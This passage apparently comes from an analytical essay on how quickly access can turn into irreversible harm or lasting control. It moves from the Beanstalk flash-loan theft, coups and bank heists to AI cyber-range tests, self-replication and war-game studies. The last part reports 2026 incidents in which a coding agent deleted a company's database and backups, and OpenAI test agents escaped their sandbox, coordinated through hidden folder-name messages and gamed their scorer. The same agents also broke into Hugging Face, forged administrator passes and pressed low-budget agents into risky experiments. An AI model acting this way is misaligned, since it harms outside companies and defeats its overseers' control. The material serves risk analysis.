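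The day before the theft, the thief deposited enough Beans to qualify to make proposals. In gmhacker.eth's reconstruction of the attack, *Hack Analysis*, this takes about 70 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth a little over $200,000. The thief filed two proposals, one to transfer Beanstalk's assets to the thief and one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025), the thief had not yet placed the harmful code on the public ledger, so nobody could read it. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* quotes the developers as having found the proposal "very strange", although they did not realise it was part of an attack.

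Proposals normally took about a week, but an emergency rule let voters carry one out after 24 hours if it had two thirds of the vote. The thief waited 24 hours and then took a *flash loan*. Lenders on Ethereum offer these without collateral because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the ledger cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* traces what happened inside that transaction:

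1. The thief borrowed five kinds of coin worth about $1.04 billion in total.
2. The thief exchanged these for the kinds of token that gave votes in Beanstalk and deposited them. This gave the first proposal more than 78% of the vote.
3. The thief invoked the emergency rule, and Beanstalk's software sent its assets to the thief.
4. The thief exchanged those assets for the coins needed to repay the lenders, repaid them, and was left with about 24,830 ether.

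The thief emptied Beanstalk in 13 seconds, according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022). That is about how long Ethereum then took to add a new block of transactions to its ledger. Defenders had even less time than that, because nobody could intervene between the first step of the theft and the last. About three hours later, the thief moved the ether into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from.

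Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the thief kept about $76 million. Much of the difference was in Beans, whose price fell by about 90% after the attack. The developers shut off voting, paused the system and destroyed the Beans still in the thief's hands, according to their own statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). This stopped further losses but did not recover the ether. They also offered to let the thief keep 10% if the thief returned the rest.

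The thief needed some things for much longer than others.

| What the thief needed | For how long | Who could have taken it away |
|---|---|---|
| Enough Beans to file a proposal | About a day | Nobody, since the thief owned them |
| A proposal that was still open | 24 hours | The developers, if they had shut off voting sooner |
| About $1.04 billion in loans | One transaction | Nobody while the transaction ran |
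| More than two thirds of the votes | One transaction | Nobody while the transaction ran |
| Somewhere to keep the proceeds | Indefinitely | Anyone who could trace and seize them |

The Beanstalk thief never owned the votes and needed only two things that lasted, both modest by comparison: a plan that could survive a day in public view and a place to hide $76 million. Someone who only wanted to ruin Beanstalk would not have needed the hiding place.

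### Longer delays and longer memories

The thief was vulnerable only during the 24-hour wait. If the developers would have needed three days on average to see through the disguise, then under the constant-rate model the thief had a 72% chance of staying undetected for one day and would have had about a 10% chance of staying undetected for seven.

This theft would have failed under Beanstalk's ordinary voting route. gmhacker.eth explains that this route counted votes only after voting had closed, by which time the thief would have had to repay a flash loan. To win that way, the thief would have needed to hold around a billion dollars of deposits for days. Lenders ask for collateral on longer loans, and other depositors would have had time to notice that a newcomer held most of the votes. The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* quotes the project's leaders, who blamed the theft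 on their failure to use a vote count that could resist flash loans.

Another defence is to give more weight to votes that people have held for longer. Wango and colleagues propose recording everyone's holdings in each block of the ledger and calculating votes from a weighted sum of those records. In the simplest version, a person's votes depend on their average holding over the past 30 days. Suppose other depositors hold $300 million throughout that time. Someone who borrows $1 billion for one transaction gets no votes, because the loan never appears in the records. Someone who holds it for one day counts as holding $33 million and gets 10% of the vote. To reach two thirds, the thief would have to keep the billion for 18 days, which is close to possession.

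Curve Finance, a currency exchange on Ethereum, already uses a related rule. Its voters lock up their tokens for up to four years, and a longer lock brings more votes. Wango and colleagues know of no successful flash-loan attack on its voting. However, such rules shut out newcomers and entrench old holders. A long delay also slows urgent repairs, which is why Beanstalk had an emergency route.

A delay is useful only if someone is checking the proposals. Another project, Synthetify, gave its members seven days to vote. In 2023 an attacker spent two months filing more than 20 meaningless proposals there to see whether anyone would object, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid the theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 26 of these organisations and found that, on average, holders used only about 5% of all tokens to vote.

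The members of Indexed Finance, whose project had been declining for two years, did notice in time. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying its tokens and then proposed to take control of its funds. A founder appealed for help, and members narrowly voted the proposal down. Six days later, a second attacker bought more tokens than the first. This time the members could not win the vote, but they had already filed a proposal that would have locked the funds permanently, out of everyone's reach. It was due to take effect first, so the attacker settled for about $10,000.

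Some attackers bypass the delay. In April 2025, someone obtained an administrator's wallet at UPCX, a payment project that required a seven-day wait before withdrawals. The wallet could also change the software, and the wait did not apply to such changes, so the thief removed the wait and took 18.4 million tokens in one transaction. An AI agent that helps maintain the software monitoring it would have a similar opportunity, like the one Shlegeris describes in a datacentre.

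How much of a theft people can undo also depends on who is willing to help. In 2016, a thief took about $50 million from The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum. Most Ethereum users adopted a version of the ledger in which the theft had not happened, while a minority kept the original, which still runs today. Nobody rewrote the ledger for Beanstalk, though its users lost more. In the model's terms, the repairable share of the harm was high for The DAO and low for Beanstalk, even though both thefts took place on Ethereum.

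The Beanstalk theft shows that borrowed access lasting seconds can cause irreversible harm if a system automatically carries out the instructions of its voters or password holders. Afterwards, the developers replaced the vote with a wallet whose transactions several people must approve, so that people would review instructions before they took effect. But Beanstalk was a small, experimental project that had concentrated all its power in one automated step, and few institutions that could cause mass deaths work that way.

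### Coups

Plotters who attempt a coup also begin with power that belongs to others, but they want to keep it. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup, in which plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. The soldiers and tanks belong to the state, and the soldiers obey the plotters because the orders come through the usual chain of command. They may stop as soon as someone with more authority tells them to.

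The political scientist Naunihal Singh studies why some coup attempts succeed. According to the publisher's summary on Perlego, his book *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, contrasts Singh's explanation with Luttwak's. Luttwak treats a coup as something like a battle, which the faster and more skilful side wins. Singh argues that officers mostly want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they support whoever they think the others will support. On Singh's account, a plotter who seizes the television station should use the broadcast to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded.

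On this account, the plotters' most important resource is other people's expectations, which can change within an hour. Before that happens, the plotters have to secure more lasting sources of power, such as command of the army, a new government and control of its money.

A coup succeeded in Gabon on 30 August 2023. *Much Ado About Coups with Naunihal Singh* (McBrien, Singh and Patja, 2023) describes how soldiers and senior officers took over government buildings and communications in the capital. They confined President Ali Bongo to his residence and declared an end to his family's 56 years in power. Their leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, commanded the Republican Guard, which protects the president. Within a week he had become interim president, and in April 2025 he won a presidential election. He had borrowed the guard's loyalty for a night and used it to gain an office that gave him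 command of the whole army.

In February 1936, a group of Japanese officers, mostly lieutenants and captains, rebelled with more than a thousand soldiers. They assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. By Orbach's account, the army's leaders were divided on the first day, and those who favoured the coup had the stronger position. The rebels then hesitated, and the emperor ordered the generals to suppress them, threatening to lead the Imperial Guard against them himself. Over the next three days the army turned against the rebels, and the rebels' own soldiers deserted. The officers had held much of central Tokyo for days, but their control depended on soldiers who could desert.

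Orbach uses this case to argue against Singh, who thinks ideology matters little to a coup's outcome. Japanese officers regarded the emperor as divine, so his word mattered more to them than any guess about which side would win. Orbach also objects that Singh's data begin in 1950 and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. But both agree that a coup can collapse without a military defeat. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were abandoning the plotters, who then lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament.

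A coup can succeed at first and still fail. People often told Luttwak that plotters had used his 1968 handbook on coups as a guide. In a 1979 preface, reprinted in the Ukrainian edition (Luttwak 2024, *Державний переворот*), he writes that he knew of only one case where this was proven. That coup was very successful at first, then failed with great loss of life.

Preparing a coup can also take far longer than carrying it out. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls plotters who told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He later learned that some of them had begun plotting years earlier. Like the Beanstalk thief, they needed a lasting intention and brief control.

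An AI that could send orders through a military network might, like coup plotters, get soldiers to move before anyone questioned the orders. It would then have the plotters' second problem of keeping the soldiers obedient, because they could stop obeying once a commander they trusted contradicted the orders. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station and declared victory on air, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. An AI that could forge voices or control many channels at once would make such a reply harder to believe, though Orbach thinks controlling every channel of information in a modern country is next to impossible.

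Singh finds that coups by senior generals succeed more often than those by junior officers, because generals have the connections and influence to make victory look certain. An AI holds no rank, so it would have to act through someone who does, or become an adviser such people trust, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

### Fast harms that people partly reversed

Two financial episodes show what people can recover after a harm that happened too fast for them to stop. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, which had already dropped about 4% that day, fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators later traced the start of this *flash crash* largely to one investment company's automated program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts in a volatile market. Other trading programs reacted to the falling prices and to each other. Some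 shares briefly traded at one cent.

When the price of the futures dropped too fast, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. That evening, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, which covered more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Anyone who had sold at half price got nothing back, because the cutoff was 60%.

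In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's connection to the international payments network to send 35 false instructions, for transfers totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the country kept some of its reserves. Staff in New York stopped 30 of the transfers, worth $850 million. The other five, worth $101 million, went out. Bangladesh recovered a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka after a bank queried a spelling mistake in the recipient's name. The remaining $81 million reached a bank in Manila and then disappeared into casinos. Bangladesh later got back about $15 million of it, which left the thieves with about 7% of what they had tried to take.

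The thieves gave themselves more time to withdraw the money by sending the instructions on a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time staff in Dhaka understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Most of the money had left the Manila accounts before the bank there acted on the request to freeze it. Those accounts had been open since May 2015, and American prosecutors, who blame North Korean hackers, trace the intrusion into Bangladesh Bank's network back to early that year. The theft took one night to carry out, but it required about a year of unnoticed access and accounts ready to receive the money.

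An AI system could prepare in much the same way, and it would not need to wait for a weekend if it could act in many places at once and set off more alarms than staff could answer. But both repairs relied on existing arrangements. The exchanges had a complete record of every trade and the authority to cancel them, and the banks had an agreed procedure for returning money. Most physical harms have no equivalent, and even the banks' procedure was of little use once the $81 million had been withdrawn as cash.

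## Laboratory tests: what AI systems can finish in a limited time

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank prepared for about a year and then carried out the theft in one night. Researchers can time AI systems at similar work by simulating a company's network, giving a model access to it and recording how far it gets. Some of these tests measure whether a model can finish a harmful action inside an access window, and others measure the skills it would need for conversion. METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, don't measure either of these.

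### Attacks on simulated companies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps and nine milestones, and includes exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. This range tests a kind of harm that needs only brief access, because the company cannot make its data secret again once a thief has copied it.

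Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI published these results in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance would give the newer version a lead this large nearly one time in five even if the two were equally capable. But the newer version also finished a range called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had finished before, so some of the improvement is probably real.

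AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, rather than to a set amount of time. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes. But the simulated company was an easy target. AISI had given the model access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended companies, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

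AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the fictional company's research division.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run that finished on this cyber range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which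 AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched less than three months later, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

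Under the constant-rate model, these times give a rough idea of how quickly defenders would have to respond. The table shows the chance that an attack finishes before they cut it off.

| Time the attack takes | Access lasts 8 hours on average | Access lasts 24 hours on average | Access lasts 3 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (fastest run) | 52% | 80% | 93% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra, median) | 15% | 53% | 81% |
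| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra, median) | 0.5% | 17% | 55% |

A company that takes a day on average to cut off an intruder would stop most attacks at GPT-6 Astra's speed and slightly fewer than half at GPT-6.2 Astra's. It would have to bring that average down to just under nine hours to be as safe against the newer model as it was against the older one.

Real attacks could take longer than these. Because of a setup error, the models could reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, although they had no passwords. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching.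 An attacker trying to avoid notice might also work more slowly. The goal was narrow, and the network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

AISI thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

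Administrative control gives an intruder much wider borrowed access, but it is not yet harm or possession. The intruder could then wipe the research files within minutes, or create hidden accounts that would keep working after the company discovered the break-in. AISI counted a run as solved before either could happen, so the test measures how long a model needs to reach the point where a strike or conversion becomes possible.

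Who can end the access also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI can cut off a customer whose agent is attacking a company, even if the company has noticed nothing. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because AISI has found that such models trail the best ones by four to six months. OpenAI could not switch those off, so the victim or the owner of the computers running the model would have to stop the attack.

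### Task length and running time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed with a given reliability. If a model has a 50% time horizon of four hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on software tasks that take an expert four hours. The model might finish such a task in ten minutes or in two days. The time horizon therefore does not measure whether a model could finish a task before its access is withdrawn, though people often mistake it for the time the model needs.

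METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, but regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was then using. AISI had the same problem measuring time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so they were too easy to show where it would begin to fail. The estimates are also less precise than they look, because AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

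In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models continued to improve quickly on tasks whose results a computer can check, but did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

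In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that such measurements overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems complete much shorter tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam thinks the results differ because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as a success or failure, and such tasks are tidier than most work.

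His criticism is weaker for break-ins than for many other tasks. An intruder learns at once whether a password works, as a programmer learns whether a program runs. Staying hidden for a year gives far less feedback, because a defender who notices something may keep quiet and watch. If models keep improving faster at tasks where they can check their own success, they may be able to carry out short strikes well before they can hold resources against people who want them back. This is an inference from software and research tasks, and a model good enough at short tasks might need to do only a few long ones.

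### Copying itself and staying hidden

An AI that wanted to survive the loss of its developer's computers would need a copy of its weights, other computers to run them on, money to pay for those computers, and a way to keep running. AISI tests these skills separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Even so, AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in the real world.

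High scores on separate skills are compatible with that judgement. If an AI had to complete four stages in a row and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four 13% of the time. At 90% a stage, it would do so 66% of the time, so a moderate improvement in each skill could greatly raise the chance of completing all four.

The skills also improved unevenly. In 2025, Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues published AISI's test suite, *RepliBench*. They found that models could already rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Those weaknesses affect the step from a brief escape to lasting control. However, these findings predate the Astra models, so they are weak evidence about what AI systems can do now.

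For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It studied the agents' abilities and alignment, and how the companies monitored them. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used the models.

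METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal *rogue deployment*, METR's term for a set of agents that run autonomously without people knowing about it. This is a judgement of plausibility based on several kinds of evidence, not a count of successful attempts. The pilot study covered four companies over one month and ended before OpenAI released either Astra model.

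Starting a rogue deployment would only begin the conversion. If the agents were running on the company's own machines, the company could shut them down as soon as it found them. Suppose its checks would find a hidden deployment after two weeks on average. Under the constant-rate model, the deployment would have a 93% chance of surviving for a day but only about a 0.2% chance of surviving for three months. It would be far more useful for a quick strike, or for copying weights to another company's servers, than for slowly gathering resources on the company's machines. Shlegeris's imagined AI, which controls its datacentre for a month, avoids this problem by tampering with the checks.

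### Authority over simulated weapons

If a government gave an AI dangerous authority, the AI would not have to break into anything. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested what language models would do with such authority. In each game, copies of one model governed eight fictional countries. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and a separate language model described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues ran the games with five models, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

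All five models escalated conflicts in at least some games, often suddenly and unpredictably. They tended to build up their arms, which led to more conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of their explanations cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as an assistant.

Developers have since replaced all five models, so the study is mainly of historical interest. It had no human players, so it is hard to know whether people would have been more careful in the same games. A model may also treat a game about invented countries as a story in which nuclear war is a plausible plot. One model played every side in each game, so the study could not show how a model behaves towards a calmer opponent.

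Even rare use of nuclear weapons would matter if real governments gave a model this authority. If a model made ten decisions a day and chose to launch once in a thousand decisions, the chance of at least one launch within a year would be 97%. In Christiano's terms, a single decision could destroy so much that retraining the model afterwards would come too late. Each turn represented one day, so the games cover only two weeks of such authority. They also included no officer who could refuse the order.

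### Tests with a defender

In AISI's ranges, METR's software tasks and Rivera's war games, nobody tries to take away the model's access while it is working. The results therefore probably overstate how often an AI would succeed against people who were paying attention. The error is likely to be larger for conversion than for a strike, because lasting control has to survive repeated attempts to remove it.

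In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against simulated networks, first undefended and then protected by AI defenders that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them during the attack. Without defenders, the attacker captured every target in two test networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Against the most effective defence, it captured none in the hour allowed. In a simulation of a military intelligence network, defenders cut the number of machines the attacker took over from 16 to zero.

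On a simulated business network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%. Under the constant-rate model, tripling the time an attack takes cubes its chance of success, so an 80% chance falls to 51% and a 50% chance falls to 12.5%.

A smaller model defending the same network detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 and removed some of the attacker's malware, which Opus 4.6 had failed to do. But it did not change the stolen passwords and it locked itself out, so the attacker still took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

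Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defenders will keep pace as AI improves, since both sides can use the same models. The smaller model's results suggest that this depends on the defender being capable enough for the network it has to protect. Several members of the team work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and others work for the firm that supplied some of the networks, so independent replication would be useful. The defenders could also change settings on live machines without human approval, which real companies may hesitate to allow, and mistakes did not interrupt any real business.

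A company that wants to respond within minutes may still have to let an AI act on its own. In one arrangement the team tested, a single defender had administrative control of every machine in the network. Its owners would be giving it the same access that Shlegeris's AI gets by planting a hidden flaw, and they would then need a way to withdraw that access quickly.

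## Incidents: how long AI agents had access in 2026, and what outlasted it

In 2026, AI agents damaged or broke into real systems several times, though none of these incidents was a catastrophe. In laboratory tests, researchers decide when a model's access begins and ends, but outside the laboratory somebody has to notice that something is wrong before they can cut off its access. The dates of the incidents show how long people took to react.

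### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. The resulting outage lasted about 30 hours, or 12,000 times as long as the deletion.

Like the Beanstalk theft, the deletion was over too quickly for anyone watching to stop it. Under the constant-rate model, people would have had to cut the agent off within 13 seconds on average to have even a 50% chance of interrupting it.

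PocketOS later recovered the data with its hosting company's help, although the loss had looked irreversible after nine seconds, when both the database and the backups were gone. To make the loss permanent, the agent would also have had to stop the hosting company from restoring the data, which would have taken longer and required access to the host's own systems.

PocketOS still lost 30 hours, and it recovered only because someone else could still restore what the agent had deleted. Otherwise, the same nine seconds would have done permanent harm, without the agent needing any more access or skill.

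### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most thoroughly documented case began inside OpenAI, which in July 2026 was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software, a known flaw in it and an instruction to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called the *flag*. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

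Published accounts date the start of the attack differently because they follow different systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August counts from 8 July, when agents reached the public internet through Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Hugging Face worked from logs on an outside computing environment that the agents had taken over as a base, so the reconstruction starts when they began using it.

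The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its public services, on 11 July. The best account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. By their timeline, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset at about 04:40 UTC that exposed a Hugging Face server's private files, and another agent ran commands on a server at about 16:00.

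According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by a technology company, at 22:43 the agents obtained a credential that gave them administrator rights on several internal groups of servers. OpenAI describes this first administrator access as read-only and says that early on 12 July the agents showed they could make changes. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC.

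The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about 58 hours. This is consistent with the "roughly two and a half days" that skybrian quotes from Hugging Face in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The longer figure of four and a half days counts from 9 July and includes two days the agents spent looking for a way in.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 44% of them from 11 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the 17,600 failed. The failures did not get the agents locked out, so they could keep trying. In the earlier calculation about acting now or waiting, these conditions favour many clumsy attempts over one careful one.

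The 11th was a Saturday. The agents seem to have arrived on a weekend by chance, since hundreds joined in as soon as one had found a way in, whereas the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank had timed their theft for a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

### A week to find out whose agents they were

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July.

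On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI then realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and told the public on 21 July.

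Hugging Face locked the agents out of its systems in about two and a half days, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, which took 12 days from the time they reached the internet. In the week between those two events, the agents could still attack other systems, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

### What the agents were after

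OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, mostly by creating folders whose names contained the messages. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

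ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to compute the flags. But they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they tried to learn how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their computed flags, without attacking anyone.

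Hugging Face had inferred a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Of the 100 agents Wijk and colleagues looked at that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. An AI model sorted the reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test and had no use for Hugging Face's computers afterwards.

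### Access lost and regained

The July attack was the second time agents had broken out of the same test. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory went down. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials.

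The alert came after one day, but OpenAI took another eight to cut off the access.

On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about 20 hours of the first new runs, agents were communicating again through a different feature of the same program. They reached the internet the same day, three days after their access was withdrawn.

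OpenAI says it trained its research model while earlier agents had an unplanned message board and internet access. Its report does not establish that the model learned from this to look for such routes. If it did, OpenAI trained the habit into the model, and the habit outlasted the access. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the company Galvanic makes the same mistake, but its AI, Sable, plans for this, and nothing indicates that OpenAI's agents did.

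A more definite case of something outlasting the access followed the July attack. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that Artifactory uses to sign its administrator passes. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material and code for forging passes that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. They made a new administrator pass and used it to gain control of OpenAI's cloud servers. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep hidden software running, since they could make a new pass whenever they wanted.

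This is conversion, although the agents possessed no machines. Whoever holds the signing key can return until the owner replaces it, even if the agents that stole it have stopped running. The later agents had not taken part in the theft and were working on a separate evaluation.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff began the clean-up by removing 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabling 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI closed most of the agents' access within days of understanding the problem. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but it had overlooked one, which ran until OpenAI found and stopped it on 29 July, nine days after the clean-up began.

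Hugging Face rebuilt the servers the agents had reached and replaced the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the agents' download of four of its private code repositories. According to noze, the agents also reached five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

### Agents near the end of their budgets

Each agent had a limited budget for its task, and many were still running when their budget was nearly gone. These agents resemble the AI in the theory section that has little reason to be cautious because it is about to lose its access. Wijk and colleagues found that other agents deliberately sought out agents with little budget left.

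The agents wanted to run experiments that could make whichever agent ran them fail its own task. In one, an agent shut down its target program to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version that other agents had planted. If the system didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail. One leading agent assigned others to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

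In an early case, an agent with a small remaining budget agreed to try to trigger a reset of its own computing environment. It announced the test but never reported back, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. Within minutes, other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the experiment.

Wijk and colleagues give no rate at which agents took such risks, so their findings cannot show how much a low budget raised the willingness to take them. The recruiters chose agents that had little to lose, and many volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their chance of a good score by seeing the flag too early. One agent with a very large budget left gave in to pressure because it judged its chances to be close to zero anyway. Another, about to submit its work, called off a risky experiment after estimating that the experiment was more likely to ruin its task than to help.

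In these experiments, some agents gave up what remained of their own chances for a benefit that only others would receive. One scheme involved leaving behind a hidden script that would send information about the scorer to the message board after the agent had finished and could no longer act. The agents mainly put their own tasks at risk, and the experiments do not show that agents short of time became more willing to harm people.

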